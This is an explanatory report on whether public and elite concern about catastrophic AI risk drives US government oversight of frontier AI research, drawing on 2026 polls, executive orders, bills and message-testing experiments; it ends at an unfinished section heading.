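# Public concern about AI risk and government oversight of frontier AI research

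## What are salience and oversight, and how could one affect the other?

Frontier AI research is the training, testing and internal use of companies' most capable AI models, before and apart from their release. Some of the scientists and executives closest to this work think it could end in catastrophe, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI systems, or damage on a national scale. Campaigners who share this fear want governments to monitor the research and, if necessary, restrain it. They spend much of their effort making other people aware of the danger, because they think an alarmed public, or alarmed officials, will get governments to act.

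The United States in 2026 fits that theory poorly. In a September poll, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Yet federal oversight remains mostly voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give agencies early access to powerful models, but one clause specifies that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). In September, six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord with Trump on safety auditing. Congress had still not agreed on a bill by December 4 (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst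 harms*, 2026).

### What salience is

Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with other issues. It is easy to confuse with concern, support for a policy, and knowledge. Suppose a voter named Dana thinks AI may well slip out of human control (concern) and would back a law requiring AI companies to get a license (support for a policy), but could not name a federal office that tests AI models (lack of knowledge). In November, she votes for whichever candidate she trusts more on grocery prices, without checking what either of them thinks about AI. She would firmly tell a pollster that she supports AI rules, but the issue has low salience for her, so a politician could ignore it without losing her vote.

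Many Americans seem to be like Dana. Navigator Research, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI but still place it behind inflation and the economy. Even the eight-in-ten figure is a weaker measure of salience than it looks, because the pollsters let people rate each goal separately. Most respondents also called protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly important, so their ratings don't show what they would give up for any one goal.

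Concern and salience can also change separately. *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (Reuters) reports that 62% of voters in October 2026 said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Over the same period, AI became a significant campaign issue. The political importance of this concern, or of a related issue such as data centers, apparently grew even though the concern itself hardly changed.

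All this concerns public salience, the weight that ordinary citizens give the issue. Elite salience is the weight that officials, legislators and their advisers give it. This second group is far smaller, and a single classified briefing can quickly change its priorities. Either group can be alarmed about AI risk while the other is not.

### The ladder of oversight

Oversight here means everything a government does to learn about AI development and to constrain it. These activities can be thought of as a series of ordered levels.

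1. Voluntary information. A developer chooses to give officials documents about a new model and how it trained the model. If it declines, nothing happens.
2. Mandatory reporting. The law obliges developers to report. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements, which Trump revoked in January 2025, as Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, recounts.
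3. Government testing. Officials examine the model themselves. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would make developers open certain models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The agency would get 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, according to MeriTalk, in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
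4. Independent audit. Outside specialists check a company's models and safety practices. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want auditors to have on-site access, including to a model's internal workings, from the start of its development.
5. Licensing. A company needs permission before it acts, much as a drug maker cannot sell a medicine until it has put the medicine through proper testing.
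6. Power to halt. The government orders a stop. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and thereby forced them out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

The first four rungs are monitoring, the part of oversight that gathers information. The last two constrain.

The ladder conflates how deeply a government looks with whether a company may refuse. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and later reached similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The companies consented to this testing, so the statement "the US tests frontier models"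 is true but fairly misleading if it leaves that out.

Consent may also be less free than it sounds. The Center for American Progress calls the federal framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), reached much the same view in June, after the government had pulled Fable and had apparently asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few US companies. They have a point, because a firm that has just watched a competitor lose its flagship product has good reason to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework by October 13, so outsiders can't easily check how far the pressure goes. But these interventions targeted products at or around their release, and neither organization's account describes officials stopping a training run.

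### Why research is harder to see than a product

The usual definition of frontier AI, from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), is highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" matters because developers often do not know what a model can do until they have tested it heavily, so a definition limited to models with proven dangers would catch them too late. As a rough first marker, the paper suggests training computation of around 10^26 arithmetic operations, but it concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

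The June order instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. A model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently fall outside that definition.

Wherever the line between research and product is drawn, a released product generates information that research does not, because millions of people use it and some of them try to break it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a user who found a nonsense string that made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI first deployed the model. Nobody had to order that inspection, whereas inside a company only employees and the people they let in can examine a model. A regulator who doesn't know about a training run cannot ask about it.

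Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that dangerous research matters less than dangerous products just because a model in the laboratory has not yet reached the public. Thieves can steal a model before release. Companies use unreleased models internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Developers may never sell some models because they want to use them to produce something else, such as intellectual property. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that favors mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

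The timing of the American arrangements depends on when a developer shares or releases a model. The June order's access window is up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is compulsory and would also require information about training, but its review also comes before release. A model that a company keeps to itself has no release date from which to time a review. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues criticized many early government initiatives for leaving out systems still in research and development, and said that tests shortly before deployment come late.

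Governments occasionally require approval at the research stage. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they test one. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess who might gain access to them, and submit to inspection. Both sets of rules cover physical things that regulators can find. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing hardware, so Bengio and colleagues want regulators to monitor supercomputer use as well as the models.

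### Four routes from awareness to oversight

Elections are the obvious way for salience to affect oversight. People learn about the risk, come to weigh it heavily, find out where candidates stand, and vote accordingly. Politicians notice, and the winners, or incumbents worried by the result, pass a law. Any of these steps can fail. For example, about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and voters who see no difference between the parties on this issue can't use it to choose between them.

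It also matters what people are voting about. After the November 2026 midterms, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll asked about the two together, so it doesn't show how many voters were concerned about frontier AI. The same electorate passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and voters can object to a data center's noise and its effect on their power bills without having a view on training runs. To confirm that salience affects oversight through voters, we would want to see candidates gain or lose votes over frontier oversight in particular. We would also want to see legislators from places where the issue is salient shift further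 than their colleagues from elsewhere, and shift after the voters did.

Attention can matter even when nobody's vote changes. Legislators have few hearing days and small staffs, and most problems get neither hearings nor staff time. Political scientists call this sorting process agenda-setting. For example, an incident or a campaign puts AI risk in the news, a committee chair schedules a hearing, and staff who now need something to propose revive an old draft, which becomes a bill. Advocacy groups spend money to attract this kind of attention. In December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, for a halt to all frontier development.

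But related problems compete for space on the agenda. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) lists promised investigations into AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses, among other things. It also cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A dated sequence from news coverage to hearings to an enacted rule would confirm the agenda route, provided the rule addresses the problem that made the news. Hearings alone would confirm only the first half of the route, from coverage to hearings.

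Officials can also learn of a danger without the public playing any part. A developer or an agency discovers a worrying capability, security officials hear about it and persuade their superiors, and the executive acts with powers it already has. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in April 2026 a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. The June executive order followed within about two months. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) credits Mythos and a rival OpenAI system with reshaping the administration's policy.

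Briefings and drafts that predate public attention would help confirm this explanation, as would rules that match what officials had learned rather than what voters fear. The order fits the second pattern fairly well, because its threshold is based on cyber capability, while voters' most widely shared worry is about jobs.

Concern could also lead to oversight through the companies. Executives become worried themselves, or expect their staff, customers or the public to turn on them, so they change their own conduct or ask for rules. Officials then write into law what the industry already does or has said it will accept. Anderljung and colleagues note that self-regulation often serves as the foundation for formal regulation. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published a paper calling for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent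 audits. The Decoder attributed this to both real safety concern and business interest, since compulsory reviews favor large, rich firms and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. So a request for rules is weak evidence of alarm if the rules would hurt the firm's rivals more than the firm. Better evidence would be a company accepting a burden its competitors escape, before any government proposed it.

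Companies can push the other way too. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the White House canceled a signing ceremony for the order hours before it was due to begin, reportedly because of phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the access window reduced from 90 days to 30.

### Why a shared rise proves little

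Salience and oversight can rise together without one causing the other, because a third factor can drive both. Suppose that over two years, laboratories reveal a dangerous new capability four times. Each time, newspapers run frightening stories and a security agency, briefed separately, tightens a rule. Salience and oversight would be perfectly correlated, rising in the same four months, even though the agency would have tightened all four rules without any press coverage.

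Oversight can also raise salience, because executive orders, hearings and public disputes between a government and an AI company all make news. Sometimes oversight changes for reasons that have little to do with salience or public worry. American developers' reporting duties ended in January 2025 because a new president revoked his predecessor's order, and a collapse in public worry isn't needed to explain that.

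Researchers can separate the possible causes by looking for cases where only one was present. If officials learn of a danger in secret and act, the public cannot have pushed them. If a rule follows a film or viral interview that frightened voters but gave officials no new information, the public probably pushed them to act. Comparing places that face the same AI models with different levels of worry also helps, because the technology is roughly constant, although their politics differ. Mythos is a poor test because Anthropic announced it openly. Officials and newspaper readers heard about it in the same month, so the timing of the June order cannot show whether officials' alarm or the public's led to it.

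## How much does the public care about AI risk, and which risks?

Most Americans worry about AI, and large majorities want the government to do something about it. Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, online for Reuters over six days ending October 5, 2026. Of the voters, 62% feared for humankind's future, and 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all. A third of Republicans shared that view of the administration.

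Pollsters who ask different questions about AI find similar levels of concern. In September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported. In a series of Fox News polls, each of about 1,000 registered voters, 63% said in December 2025 that they were extremely or very worried about AI. In January, six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly (Fox News, 2026). In May, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026).

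### Which worries are growing?

Trends in public concern are harder to establish than levels, because pollsters keep changing their questions. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey evidence in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. They note that small differences in terminology can change the answers a lot. Comparing one pollster's 2023 figure with another's 2026 figure is therefore mostly uninformative, and the usable evidence on trends comes from the few questions that pollsters have repeated.

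Concern has grown on some of these questions. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to Dreksler and colleagues. The share of voters who told Fox News they were extremely or very worried rose seven points in the two years to December 2025, and 13 points among voters under 30. In the Reuters polls, opposition to letting AI choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. Opposition to data centers rose faster, from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61% that summer, according to PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

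But the share of voters who fear for humankind's future barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026, even though in the meantime Americans had read about AI agents hacking into corporate networks and heard prominent researchers warn of an existential threat. Perhaps the people open to the idea that AI threatens humanity had already accepted it by 2025. Concern about AI has held steady before. In January 2023, 73% of adults thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same share as in April 2015.

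It's also possible that people became more afraid but their answers didn't show it. Ipsos asked whether AI *could* get out of control, so a voter who raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 60% between the two polls could honestly have given the same answer both times. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would need to ask people repeatedly how likely they think a catastrophe is.

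### Jobs first, extinction further down

These surveys don't put every worry on a single list, so a ranking has to combine questions with different wording. The table below draws on the Reuters poll, two Gallup polls, and Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on October 4. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports the Gallup poll from May, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the one from September.

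| Worry | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in general | AI is a threat to American workers | 84% of voters | Reuters |
| A data center nearby | Opposes building one in the local area | 70% of adults | Jones |
| Loss of control and extinction | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% of voters | Reuters |
| The economy | Very concerned about AI's role in it | 50% of adults | Pew Research Center |
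| One's own job | Worries that technology could make it obsolete | 27% of workers | Saad |

The order is approximate. For example, Pew's 50% includes only people who chose the strongest answer, and would be higher if it included those who were somewhat concerned.

Still, jobs are the main concern. More voters see AI as a threat to American workers than say the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Yet most of them seem to be worried about other people's jobs. Only 27% of workers fear for their own, up seven points in a year. Dreksler and colleagues found the same gap in older surveys. In 2023, 53% of American adults expected AI to raise unemployment, while in early 2025, 31% worried that their own type of work would be automated. If people vote mainly on threats to themselves, the 84% overstates how much AI's effect on jobs will matter in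 an election.

Concern about electricity bills is difficult to separate from other objections to data centers. Local critics told PBS that the buildings are loud, use up energy and water, reduce property values and raise utility bills. Nearly three-quarters of adults told Pew they were very concerned about the price of gas and energy, but AI can't account for much of that concern, because the figure was 43% in January, before the war with Iran.

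Loss of control and extinction share a row because Ipsos put them in the same question. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and cause serious but limited damage could not answer it accurately. AP-NORC asked about control alone, as a goal for the government, and it scored about as high as protecting workers, even though loss of control is 22 points behind jobs as a threat. The likely reason for the difference is that "keeping AI under human control" covers a great deal, from weapons to customer-service bots, and hardly anyone would object to it.

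Concern about children is the hardest to rank because these polls offer no comparable figure for it. People do raise it, including a science teacher in Utah who told the Associated Press that "you've got to protect kids" from AI, though she uses it to write assignments. It is unclear how many voters would put this concern above their jobs.

### Party is a better guide than age

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on almost every question, but the gap varies a lot. In the May Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public interest ahead of innovation. In the Reuters poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. On data centers, 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans support limits on construction.

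The parties agree on the principle but disagree about slowing AI down. Trump's enthusiastic support for AI and data centers may partly explain this disagreement. It may also explain why 57% of his MAGA supporters told Fox News in January that they were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, while 63% of all voters were not. The share of all voters who lack confidence has stayed about the same since 2023, under presidents of both parties.

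Poll results by age are inconsistent. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor careful development. In January, the older group was more likely to say AI use was moving too fast. In May, 84% of the older voters and 69% of the younger ones called regulation urgent. In September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people 60 and over.

Some of this may be noise, because if 150 of the 1,000 people in a Fox poll are under 30, the margin of error for that group alone is about eight points. Wording probably matters too, since the December question set caution against staying ahead of countries like China, and older voters may worry more about that competition. Young people also have more to lose from restrictions because they use AI far more, and 45% of them told Fox in January that it had helped them. Many could therefore be nervous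 about AI but in no hurry to regulate it, so a campaign takes a risk if it assumes young voters will naturally support AI rules.

### Why salience can be 1% or 56%

So far, these measures cover concern and support for policies. Measuring salience requires separate questions, and the results vary greatly with the type of question.

The most demanding type of question is open-ended. Every month, Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer suggests no answers, people can name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the responses into categories. In July 2026, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% named immigration and 11% named the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). AI has no category of its own, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than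 0.5%. That category got 1% in each of Gallup's next two polls, and earlier figures from Gallup (2026) show that it had not exceeded 1% since at least November 2025.

Gallup may have filed a few AI worries under other categories. But in July only 1% of respondents named unemployment, and 4% gave answers that Gallup grouped under "other" non-economic problems. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total would be about 5%. Pew also asked voters an open-ended question before the midterms. Government ethics came second to the economy with just 9%, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, so no more than 9% can have named AI.

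Open-ended survey questions record whatever comes to mind first, so they don't distinguish a voter who ranks AI fifth from one who has never thought about it. AI could rise from twentieth to fifth among most people's concerns without much change in the share who name it.

Pollsters can instead read out a list, which reminds people of issues they would not have mentioned, and some polls make people choose among them. In an October poll reported in Rowland's *Poll* (2026), 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21, and 46% chose inflation. The same pollster had offered only 19 options in March, when 37% chose inflation, so comparing the two figures is slightly unreliable. AI does better on lists than on open questions, but other issues still rank higher. In a September Emerson poll, the war with Iran ranked first, and AI regulation came just after immigration and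 gas prices. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

In other versions, people rate each issue separately, so they don't have to choose between them. Gallup has measured concern about climate change both ways, and the results are very different. About 1% of adults named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem in Gallup's open question through the summer of 2026. In October, 29% of registered voters rated climate change "extremely important" to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Climate was last of the 11 issues on that list. Voters and adults are slightly different groups, but that can't account for a figure roughly thirty times larger, so nearly all of the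 difference must come from how Gallup asked the question.

Pollsters can also ask people after they have voted whether an issue was a factor in their choice. This question also doesn't require them to rank issues, and people are not always good judges of why they voted as they did. The November exit poll asked this type of question and got 56% for "AI and data centers". That is compatible with the 1% figure, because hardly anyone thinks of AI first when asked about the country's problems, but a majority will agree that it mattered to their vote when a pollster mentions it.

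How much people hear about an issue can differ from how much it matters to their vote. In a June survey of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy, 48% had seen, read or heard a lot about AI recently, while 36% had heard a lot about health care costs. Yet health care tied for first place on Gallup's October list.

Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, told Rowland that the national debt ranks similarly low among public concerns because it is abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives, whereas everyone feels rising prices. Human extinction is also very abstract. A noisy data center nearby is more like the price of gasoline, because residents notice it in their daily lives.

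### What did the 56% mean?

The exit-poll figure is the best evidence that AI influenced votes in 2026, but the question combined AI with data centers, so the figure doesn't show which concerns mattered to voters. If 56 of 100 voters called the combined issue a crucial or major factor, 40 of them might be angry about a local data center, 12 afraid for their jobs, and four afraid of losing control of AI. Or four might be angry about a data center and 40 afraid of losing control. The result would be 56% in both cases, but Congress would have good reason to write very different laws.

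CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. This is apparently the same item under a different description. If voters also understood it to mean data centers, many of them were answering a question about the physical facilities.

It is also hard to separate opposition to data centers from concern about AI, because the two go together. In the CBS results, people who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose a data center in their community, while people who thought AI would help society were more open to one. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI will harm society more than help it. Voters who blame AI for the state of the world and data centers for their electricity bills may see both as a single issue.

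The 56% also combines "crucial" and "major" responses. By comparison, majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living "crucial", not counting those who called it "major" (CBS News, 2026).

A bigger sample would not solve any of this. For the same election, the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for a group of news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). But a margin of error covers only random variation in who answers, not how they understood the question.

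More direct evidence on whether the issue moved votes is mixed. Most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and CBS concluded that the opposition had benefited Democratic candidates. However, most Republicans also opposed one, and those who did still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Some of the Democrats' advantage among opponents may also have had nothing to do with data centers, because Democrats were more likely to want limits on them in the first place and would have voted for their party anyway.

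### What a legislator cannot learn from these polls

National polls are of little help to a House member who wants to know what her own voters think before deciding whether to support a bill on frontier AI research. The House has 435 districts, so the May Fox poll included only about two people per district, and the Reuters poll about eight voters.

The survey questions above also don't show which rules people want. "Stricter regulation" could mean labels on AI-generated pictures, age limits for chatbots, or a license to train a large model. None of the questions distinguishes between research inside a company and the products it sells. A voter who wants chatbots kept away from his children counts as a supporter of regulation, as does one who wants government inspectors at a training run, and there may be far more voters of the first kind.

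It is just as hard to tell who the public wants to regulate AI. When Fox made voters choose in December, 28% picked the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, which gives Congress no strong mandate. But in May, when people could assign responsibility to several bodies, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of it and 54% said the same of the industry. And in July 2023, Dreksler and colleagues report, 82% of voters agreed that tech executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. Trust in tech executives is unlikely to have risen enough after July 2023 to explain the difference. More probably, people agree with a statement when a pollster reads it to them but choose differently when they see the alternatives, so lobbyists on any side can find a respectable poll to cite.

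Most importantly, these surveys don't show how many voters would abandon a candidate who opposed the bill, so the candidate's staff have to guess. In April 2026, senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI and data centers, while 93% included inflation, and the results hardly differed by party. The exit poll seven months later ought to have weakened that view, but staffers reluctant to change their minds can correctly point out that both surveys combined AI with data centers.

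## What raises concern about catastrophic AI risk among voters and lawmakers?

Polls are a poor way to find out what makes people afraid of AI, because most of the country hears the same news at about the same time. Experiments can avoid this problem by showing alarming material to people chosen at random and comparing them with people who did not see it. Results so far suggest that warnings of catastrophe make people somewhat more likely to believe in it, but are less effective than warnings about more ordinary problems at making them want to act.

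### Headlines about extinction change beliefs a little

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Most participants read five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, these described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, reported immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or praised AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

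All participants then rated what AI might do. The table gives the change in average rating among people who read the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the last column corrects for this. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

| Belief | Month and scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
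|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
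| Immediate harms would have a large impact | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point, which is a fair amount for five headlines. The effect looks smaller on a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points. That is only about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, compared with about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5 for the 0.25-point rise. The effect is probably real, but its size depends partly on the answer format.

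The headlines did not reliably make people less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of this, a 0.42 drop in worry in May, just missed significance after correction and did not reappear in June. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence that individuals don't get distracted from immediate harms, but leaves open whether officials do.

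Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may come from thinking about AI for a few minutes. That would explain why the existential headlines also raised belief in immediate harms in February. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a survey website, and describe no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within a week. Even people who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than to end humanity.

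### Why belief doesn't turn into action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the strongest and the weakest, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

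Of the six themes, jobs did best, and children also did very well. Existential risk did worst overall, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract goes slightly too far in calling it the weakest theme across all demographics.

This result and Hoes and Gilardi's could both be true of Dana, the voter who worries about AI but votes on grocery prices. Reading five headlines about extinction raises her rating of the danger from 3 to 4, but she still wouldn't write to her representative about it. When asked a week later which message would make her write, she picks the one about jobs, because her brother might lose his and she knows what she would ask for.

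However, the message test is weaker evidence against extinction messages than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. They conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme", but people had to pick the strongest and weakest message in each set, which only shows how the messages compare with each other. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages would still have to pick a weakest one every time. The test also had only three messages per theme, so one bad message could pull down a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. A badly written extinction message could have lowered that theme's score in a similar way.

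Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and they appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted weapons attack is also a catastrophic risk, so this test is much weaker evidence against talking about catastrophe than against talking about extinction.

People are also bad at predicting what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a study in which Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, and they said a gentle and polite one. But when the researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent instructions worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues measured only what people said would motivate them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only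 effects on beliefs.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the risk of extinction might motivate people poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with things they can relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI. The first explanation does not fit well with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because people who shut out reminders of death should not have become more convinced by them.

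Frightening headlines may matter less than whether people can see what acting would achieve. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI is losing jobs to self-driving trucks, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everyone, and said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

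An experiment on climate policy supports this explanation. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) told some of their roughly 6,000 online participants about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. This hardly changed their belief that government responds to citizens (0.07 standard deviations) and did not make them do more for the cause. Other participants watched a short fictional story about people who campaigned for such a law. Their belief in government responsiveness rose by 0.5 standard deviations, they looked up 54% more information about climate marches, and they gave 19% more to lobbying organizations. The experiment did not test warnings of danger, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an AI campaign could gain more from a story about a successful petition than from another headline about extinction.

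Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls the difference between public worry about AI risk and participation in activism a "mobilization gap" in the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The gap is large. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London in what *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the largest protest ever held exclusively about AI's risks. One of the two main groups there campaigns on AI's existing harms, so some of the marchers had priorities other than catastrophic risk.

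### Stories work on lawmakers about as well as facts

Lawmakers are easier to reach than voters because there are few enough for one organization to email them all. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report a field experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank.

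*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emails with expert information raised engagement among legislators' offices by 28% over a control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the story. The two were about equally effective, which is somewhat surprising for such a technical subject. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics. Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators learn about the subject quickly.

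The experiment measured engagement with emails, which takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. The stories concerned AI's social, ethical and economic effects, so the experiment doesn't show how legislators would respond to a story about human extinction. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that the same emails would get less engagement today, when legislators hear about AI all the time. Stories can also backfire. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) report that advocates' messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

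Partisanship may also have become a bigger obstacle. In *How new issues become polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators, Schiff (2025) notes that early AI policymaking in the states looked bipartisan, but later developments put that in doubt. A legislator who once read an email about AI as neutral information may now check which side sent it.

In-person briefings are a more intensive way to inform lawmakers. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he met about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and had prepared briefings on 16 bills. According to the center's summary, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so when those colleagues change their minds, others follow. If the same is true of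 AI, a campaigner with limited time would do best to brief the legislator whom the others ask about technology. However, this is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested a briefing on catastrophic AI risk.

Voters still influence what lawmakers work on, but not equally. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators responded both to national politicians and to people in their own states, and that politically engaged partisans had more influence. This makes the mobilization gap more serious, because a legislator may hear more from a small group that objects to a data center than from the far larger number of people who would tell a pollster they fear for humanity.

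### Did the open letters of 2023 frighten people?

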